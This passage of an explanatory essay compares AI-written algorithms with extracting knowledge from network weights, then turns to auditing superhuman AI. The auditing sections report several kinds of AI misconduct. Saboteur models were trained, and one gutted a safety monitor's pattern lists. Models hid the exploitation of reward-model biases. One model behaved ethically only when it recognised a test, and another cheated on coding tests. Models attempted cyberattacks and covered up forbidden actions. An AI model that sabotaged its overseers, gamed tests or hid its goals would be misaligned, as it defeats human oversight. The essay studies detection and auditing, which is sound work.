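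A result simple enough to read from a network may also be simple enough to find without one. Davis makes this argument about the knots, and it applies at least as well to the Alzheimer's result, since someone familiar with the cancer research could have tested fragment lengths directly. The argument is less convincing for the dark matter formula, because the network divided a search that would otherwise have been too large. A fair comparison would give a second team the same data and the best conventional tools and see whether they reached the same result, but none of these projects included one.

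## How does reading networks compare with having AI write algorithms out?

Researchers who used neural networks to learn something about dark matter, knots and Alzheimer's disease first had to find out what the networks were using. Most of the new algorithms that AI has produced since 2022 came as text, code or proofs, so researchers could get them without reading any weights.

### Faster matrix multiplication

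Multiplying large things takes more computation than adding them, so an algorithm can be faster if it uses fewer multiplications, even if it needs more additions. For example, the complex numbers a + bi and c + di can be multiplied with three multiplications instead of the usual four (ac, bd, ad and bc), because ad and bc are needed only as the sum ad + bc, which equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a similar trick that multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 49.

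DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022), a descendant of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications by playing a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication, and the game ends when the multiplications combine to give the right product. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator to keep the versions that score best. It found a method for four-by-four matrices that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers.

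In both cases, people received an explicit list of multiplications and additions. Anyone can check such a list by expanding the brackets, as in the example with complex numbers, without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

Applied recursively to $n \times n$ matrices, the 48-multiplication method takes about $n^{2.79}$ multiplications, compared with $n^{2.81}$ for Strassen's. In November 2026, OpenAI went much further in theory with a preprint that puts the best possible exponent at 9/4, with a machine-checked proof of part of the argument (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

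### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In the logic problem 3-SAT, each condition is a list of three options, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition. With n variables, there are $2^n$ choices. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c above zero. Researchers then used this conjecture, called the exponential time hypothesis, to argue that many other problems are hard.

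OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. People received a paper and a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The algorithm also counts solutions.

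OpenAI's version takes time proportional to

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

multiplied by a much smaller factor that depends on the size of the formula. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 when n is a million. The best earlier algorithms took about $2^{0.39n}$ steps. If the constant hidden by the O were 1, the new algorithm would overtake them only when n exceeded $2^{550}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

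In the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for related problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, he predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers already use.

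### A faster Fourier transform

The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N operations for N numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that takes slightly fewer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly $N(\log N)^{0.9999999999999}$. All else being equal, this would save far less than one operation for a million numbers.

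A second, much stronger result followed on 24 November. It concerns circuits in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two available values. OpenAI proved that such circuits need about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations to compute the transform, and that only slightly more are enough. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the faster circuits process many inputs together. A polynomial of fairly low degree predicts almost all of the results, and the circuits correct the few it gets wrong, whose positions are known in advance.

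This proof also came with a Lean version. Within a day, the blogger Ikesan had rebuilt it on a home computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed, as it should. For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect implementation would be at most four or five times as fast. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep the old method, because the model leaves out the time spent moving data, which takes up most of the running time in practice.

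### Comparing the two routes

The algorithms AI has written out are much more important mathematically than those extracted from networks. EAGLE, the matrix method extracted from a transformer, is close to techniques from the 1930s, whereas the 3-SAT algorithm overturned a hypothesis that specialists had relied on for 27 years. It is also easier to show that the 3-SAT result is new, because hundreds of experts knew the problem and would have noticed an earlier solution.

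Smaller results can be more useful than larger ones. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) describes most of the recent algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they become faster only for inputs too large to occur in practice. Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning rule and the tumour feature that pathologists learned are more modest, but people can use them now. AI can also write useful algorithms. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred the rule to a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers could read and debug it.

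Written results are also easier to check. An algorithm with a proof only has to be correct, no matter how the model found it, whereas a description of a network has to match how the network works.

Lean does not check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models did this check for its 3-SAT proof. OpenAI's Lean proof for 3-SAT covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Comparing two statements is much less work than checking a whole proof or working out what thousands of neurons do.

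Reading weights has left people with a better understanding of the algorithms. Nanda and colleagues could explain nearly every part of their modular addition network, because the explanation was itself the result of their work. By contrast, the day after OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, described a construction in the solution as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Anthropic's page for the 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

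This advantage may not last long for any particular result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof a month later. They say the main ideas were theirs, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. No chess concept extracted from a network has become clearer this quickly.

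Long before AI, people could check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying a difficult manuscript, then having nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition. Readers could likewise have faithful code extracted from a network and not understand why it works.

Having AI write out an algorithm also requires a system that can express it in some precise form, though not necessarily in English. AlphaTensor, for example, produced only lists of numbers. Reading a network's weights requires only access to them, so this method can work even on a network that outputs a single number.

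### What a network can do but not state

The strongest case for continuing to read weights comes from skills that a network cannot explain because it was never trained to produce language. AlphaZero can judge that a position is good for White but cannot give a reason. Google's colon cancer model could rank patients by risk but could not say that fat cells were relevant. In 2018, Google researchers reported that a network could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do and had no reason to think possible.

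Even a model that writes fluently may be unable to describe some of its skills. Claude, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it adds numbers. The mathematical results may depend on a more valuable skill that hasn't been described. To find the 3-SAT algorithm, the model presumably had to judge which of many approaches deserved more work. The paper describes the approach that succeeded, but not how to recognise a promising one. Similarly, AlphaTensor's lists don't show how the network chose promising moves, so people who want to learn that judgment will need more than the published results.

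If a network can't write out what it has learned, people might not be able to learn it from the weights either, because there may be no short rule behind it. People can often learn from such a network without examining its weights, as Go players did by studying the moves of AI programs.

### Asking one model to explain another

The argument against people reading weights themselves is that capable AI models could increasingly do it for them. A language model can run experiments on a network that can't output an explanation of how it works, then write up the results. Models already help people read difficult proofs. For example, Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for two key properties of a construction, and it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the paper.

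Researchers have begun to automate reverse-engineering in the same way. Bissell and colleagues used agents for open-ended interpretability experiments in 2025, and several groups have since measured how well agents do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already analysed. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised its ideas. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component.

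The agent's explanations were competitive with the published ones but did not consistently match them. In some of the disagreements, the experts were wrong. They had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The agent also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. A simpler system, which asked the model for an answer based on a fixed set of experimental results, did about as well, so letting the agent design its own experiments had not helped much.

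*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 less familiar circuits. Each began as a short human-written program. Software converted the program into a transformer, which was then retrained to make its weights more realistic. One circuit computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". A component in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

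The agents received the circuit and some examples of its behaviour, and had to work out the rest. The best agent correctly assigned 79 per cent of the components to one of five general roles, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. The best score for describing the whole task was 83 per cent, but detailed descriptions of individual components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. On a circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components.

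Both studies started from circuits that someone had already located. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also automated part of the search. One agent writes sets of prompts and looks for features that respond to them distinctively, while another tests competing explanations of each feature. Unlike Haklay and colleagues, they found that repeated testing improved on explanations written in one attempt. The difference may be due to the task, since it is easier to write new prompts that test what a single feature responds to than to establish what an attention head contributes to a larger computation.

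These agents used older models than those that produced the autumn's proofs, so their scores probably understate what is possible now. But the tests measured whether agents could recover answers that people already had, and in Khan and colleagues' main test, people had written the algorithms. None of the three studies reports an algorithm new to humans.

To look for a new algorithm, researchers would need a way to score explanations without already knowing the correct one. Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether components that the agent describes in the same way are interchangeable inside the network. This check requires no human explanation, but it could miss an error if two components do the same job and share the same wrong description.

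## What does this imply for auditing systems that outperform people?

Auditors of a system that outperforms them also have to judge explanations without knowing the correct one. This is harder if the system uses concepts they don't have. Suppose an AI system that is better than any human chemist proposes a way to make a new drug, and the auditors find a direction in its activations that strongly affects the proposal. They can remove the direction and see how the proposal changes. But if the direction represents an idea no chemist has had, they may not be able to tell whether the system uses it to avoid a hazard or to create one.

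Sun and Toneva write that interpreting a model that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for it by hand. This seems too pessimistic, because following a solution is often easier than finding one. Theorists failed for decades to find the fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but they simplified the AI-written one within days. However, they had a written argument to work from, and an auditor may have only weights and activations.

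### Olah's curve

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, then harder again beyond it. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient shows how much an input counts. Somewhat larger models are much messier. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones. He thought more capable models have crisper concepts, and he had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image-recognition network. Past human level, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

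This was a hypothesis, and Olah had no superhuman general system on which to test the predicted final fall in interpretability. Hubinger, who wrote the account, suspected that this prediction came from assuming an unaided human auditor. If AI systems help the auditor, interpretability might keep rising or at least level off.

Newer evidence mostly concerns the middle of the curve. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron scored zero. By contrast, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, in which about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function (counting positive and negative activations separately), about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata, now at Goodfire,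 says the results are similar for models with trillions of weights.

These findings fit the rise in Olah's curve but not his explanation for it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were originally interpretable. Ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Lack of capacity made the concepts coarser but no more confused. For example, a small version might have one neuron for cars where a large one has many for specific kinds of car. The confused concepts in the middle of the curve may therefore have come from older designs and weaker tools.

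Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. We can also infer little from the hypothesis about what happens beyond human level. If people can label a neuron correctly, they already have its concept, so a concept new to humans would more likely be in the few per cent of neurons that nobody understands, or in a neuron whose familiar label is slightly wrong.

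### Do capable models converge on concepts people share?

Some researchers expect no final fall. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that capable models represent the world in similar ways because they all have to predict the same world. They compared which images vision models treat as similar with which captions language models treat as similar, and found that better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the best score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

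tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a forum post from November 2026, declares the hypothesis right and says that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. Even if models do converge, this doesn't follow automatically. The weaker model may share the stronger one's broad concepts but lack its finer distinctions.

Convergence among models also doesn't establish that they converge with people. Most models learned from text and photographs made by people, so we should expect them to share many human concepts. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in it, which is good evidence for some convergence with people, though their probes could detect only human concepts.

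There is also evidence that networks diverge from people. In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people and found that the more accurate networks relied less on the parts of an image that people use. Training the networks to use the same parts as people also made them more accurate, so greater accuracy does not require this divergence. In chess, Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts harder to read in a transformer's deeper layers.

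Models can also share concepts but use them in different algorithms. Sun and Toneva tested language models on working out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them received a drink. Their equivalence score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, so family mattered more than size.

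The evidence so far suggests a large but incomplete overlap between human and machine concepts. That would be enough for people to learn a lot from a network, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, who needs the overlap to include whatever is dangerous.

### What earlier successes don't guarantee

Nearly all the algorithms that researchers have recovered from networks use familiar mathematics, such as Fourier analysis or Newton's iteration. This may be a poor guide to what future networks will use, because researchers tend to find the algorithms they already have the tools to recognize. Nanda and colleagues understood the modular addition network after applying a Fourier transform to its weights, which they could do only because Fourier transforms were already known. Sun and Toneva describe a common approach in which researchers propose candidate algorithms and check which one fits the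 network, but they say it is often unclear how to come up with plausible candidates for a complex task. If a network used unknown mathematics, researchers would probably report only that some components resisted interpretation, such as the 21 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain in their Sokoban network.

The recovered algorithms also came mostly from tasks that people already did well, so they are weak evidence about tasks where the network does much better than the best human methods.

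The chess experiment is even less reassuring for auditors. Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts that Schut and colleagues taught them, those were the few that had passed the teachability filter. The filter makes sense for discovery, where one useful idea is a success and researchers can ignore the rest. But an auditor can't discard a concept just because it is hard to teach. Understanding most of a system's concepts may not be enough either. If a plan draws on ten of the system's concepts at random, auditors who understand 95 per cent of the concepts have only about a 60 per cent chance of understanding all ten.

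Auditors might also learn to describe a concept without learning to use it, as one grandmaster did. They could then understand the general idea behind a system's decision but still misjudge whether the decision was sensible.

Finally, an explanation may be incomplete. Researchers have proposed rival accounts of even tiny networks, and Wu and colleagues' account of the permutation networks gave a strong guarantee for only about half of those networks. In a larger model, a description could be right on 99.99 per cent of inputs and still miss a harmful rule that applies to one input in 100,000. Compact proofs can cover every input, but so far researchers have mostly used them on very small networks.

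### An audit may need less than a discovery

Auditors may not have to understand a system's best ideas to find out whether it is trustworthy. They could check whether it is telling the truth, has recognised that it is being tested, or is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. People have long understood deception and hidden motives, so a system could be pursuing a goal they would recognise immediately, even if its method were unfamiliar.

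Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a simple case of this at Anthropic. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five correctly. In one conversation, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and its fix emptied the lists of suspicious patterns the monitor searched for. The auditor could recognise this as sabotage without knowing anything about how the model writes code.

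The test was easy in some ways, because the researchers had not trained the models to hide the sabotage. Even so, the automated agent by itself caught only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report.

This approach works less well when recognising the harmful act takes expertise. A superhuman programmer could introduce a flaw that looks like good code to every auditor, so auditors would have to detect the intention from the model's internals. Some faults involve no bad intention, and if a system has wrongly learned that a toxic drug is safe, even a perfect lie detector won't help. Auditors may also lack the expertise to recognise that a model's knowledge is dangerous.

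### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well audits work by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Olah's team at OpenAI played an early version of this auditing game with image networks. One researcher might modify a network so that it classified pictures with both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

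In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a more subtle fault. During training, a language model's answers are often scored by a second model, called a reward model, which may have biases that the language model learns to exploit. The researchers made up 52 such biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit many of them and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited some biases that it had learned about only from the documents.

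Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and prompting the model in unusual ways. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

This result suggests that the extra access was useful, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the data, which included English descriptions of the biases. A concept that a system had invented itself would come with no such descriptions.

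Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent with chat, data and interpretability tools won 13 per cent of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. A single agent often got stuck on its first hypothesis. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the results may not carry over to other games.

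Reading models' internals did less well in a broader test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

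| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to activations. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

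Sparse autoencoders did help with scepticism about AI regulation, a behaviour that ordinary chat rarely revealed. On one model, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with them, up from one. But for a model that cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases, the autoencoder's features were about the format of programming contests, and the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. It had relevant evidence about an ordinary kind of cheating but failed to form the right hypothesis. This would presumably be even harder for an auditor who had no concept of the behaviour.

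None of these games directly tests the worry about alien concepts, because people chose every hidden behaviour and could describe it in a sentence. The success of prompting may also depend on how much models reveal in their answers. In an audit of models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its bias into words and how well an auditor did using only prompts.

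### How companies use internals

Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what examining a model's internals can add to behavioural tests. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests. However, it had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

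Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's large investment in them. This is a fair point, but the researchers had noticed that something was wrong, and they could write those prompts only because they already had the concept of a test.

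A newer method requires less guesswork. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that text, so nobody has to specify in advance what the text should be about. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test but did not mention it. The researchers checked these findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable explanations.

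This could also help with unfamiliar concepts. If a concept has no name, the text has to describe it indirectly, and the reconstruction error gives some idea of how much the description leaves out. But the two copies could also develop a private code in which ordinary words carry information that human readers don't notice, so a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that people have understood the activation.

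The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network, argued in a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that interpretability should be one of several safeguards. By the end of that year, Nanda and colleagues were "disappointed by the amount of progress" in ambitious reverse-engineering and wrote that nearly complete versions still felt far out of reach. They recommend choosing a concrete task, trying the simplest methods first and measuring whether the work helps. They don't think others should abandon the more ambitious goal, which they regard as one bet among several.

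*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This behaviour has included cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

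Lindsey also gives a reason to expect internals to become more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. *AuditBench* found that clever prompting worked best, but it used models based on Llama 3.3, from 2024, and that ranking may not last if the text of newer models reveals less. Companies therefore have good reasons to read internals, even though they have largely stopped trying to recover complete algorithms and mostly look for things that people can already name.

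### A simple weakness in superhuman Go programs

A system can outperform people overall and still lack a concept that every competent person has. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

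In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The exploit is to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

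David Wu, who developed KataGo, suggested that the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring the information comes back around, so the network counts the same liberties again. If he is right, the network learned a procedure that works for almost every group in normal play but is not the correct concept of a group's safety. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences, including retraining, and newly trained opponents beat all of them.

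An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar concept in a superhuman system is deep, because it may be wrong. It is encouraging that people who play much worse than KataGo could recognise its fault as soon as they saw it. But researchers found the fault by training another program to search for games that KataGo would lose, not by reading KataGo's weights. This suggests that auditors should also train programs to search for failures in other systems, even if they have good interpretability tools.

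### New words and models that teach

If people lack a model's concepts, they could try to create words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. The training examples determine what the word means. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

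In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words. They tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a prompt and checking whether the effect was the same. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. A person who reads a model's description of its own concepts may therefore misunderstand it.

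So far, most of these words have stood for things people already understand, such as length and flattery. To name a concept that is new to humans, researchers would first need to find examples of it, perhaps with a method like the one Schut and colleagues used in chess. People would still have to learn the concept from examples, though the word would give them a convenient way to refer to it.

Been Kim and colleagues suggested in 2025 that language models could do some of the teaching. In their proposal, called agentic interpretability, a model keeps track of what its user understands and adapts its explanations accordingly. This could have helped the grandmasters, who received only lists of moves. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a related system in which specialists such as doctors could question a model, receive explanations based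 on their own expertise and request corrections. That would make audits much more accessible, but an explanation in terms a doctor already knows might leave out what is new.

Teaching also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could teach accurately about everything except what matters to the audit. Auditors could use a model's lessons to form hypotheses, but they would need to test those hypotheses against its activations and its behaviour on new inputs.

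### Microscope AI as a safety plan

Microscope AI would avoid some of these problems, because a hidden goal does less damage in a system that never acts. But people would still act on what they extracted, and it could be wrong in ways they don't notice. For example, someone who extracted KataGo's procedure for judging groups might also copy its blind spot.

Microscope AI also requires much better interpretability than an ordinary audit does. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test may need only one direction in its activations, whereas microscope AI must extract enough of the model's knowledge to make up for not using the model directly. The leading teams have scaled back their efforts to reach this kind of understanding. AI systems can also write out algorithms and proofs that people can check, so there is less reason to extract them from a model's internals.

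Competition was always the main objection to the plan. Hubinger suggested that if one group had good interpretability tools and a strong lead over its rivals, it might be able to rely on microscopes long enough to work out how to make agents safe. This now looks unlikely, because several companies with similar capabilities already sell agents. A company that stopped selling them would lose customers and do little to reduce the risk from its competitors' agents.

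Extracted knowledge could also speed up AI development. Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning rule, for example, is a better way to train agents. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on research into induction circuits to find what an alternative to the transformer lacked, then designed a better language model.

Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. He argued that it would speed up progress much only if understanding networks turned out to be the best way to improve them, and in that case developers would also switch to designs they understood. This assumes that developers who use the improvements will also understand them, but anyone can copy a better training rule from a paper without knowing why it works.

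Microscope AI makes most sense for narrow scientific models, such as the one that led pathologists to the tumour feature. Researchers can check what they learn from these models against patients or experiments, and that knowledge is unlikely to make other AI systems much more capable. But nobody was planning to turn the tumour model into an agent, so using it as a microscope is good science that does little to make AI safer.
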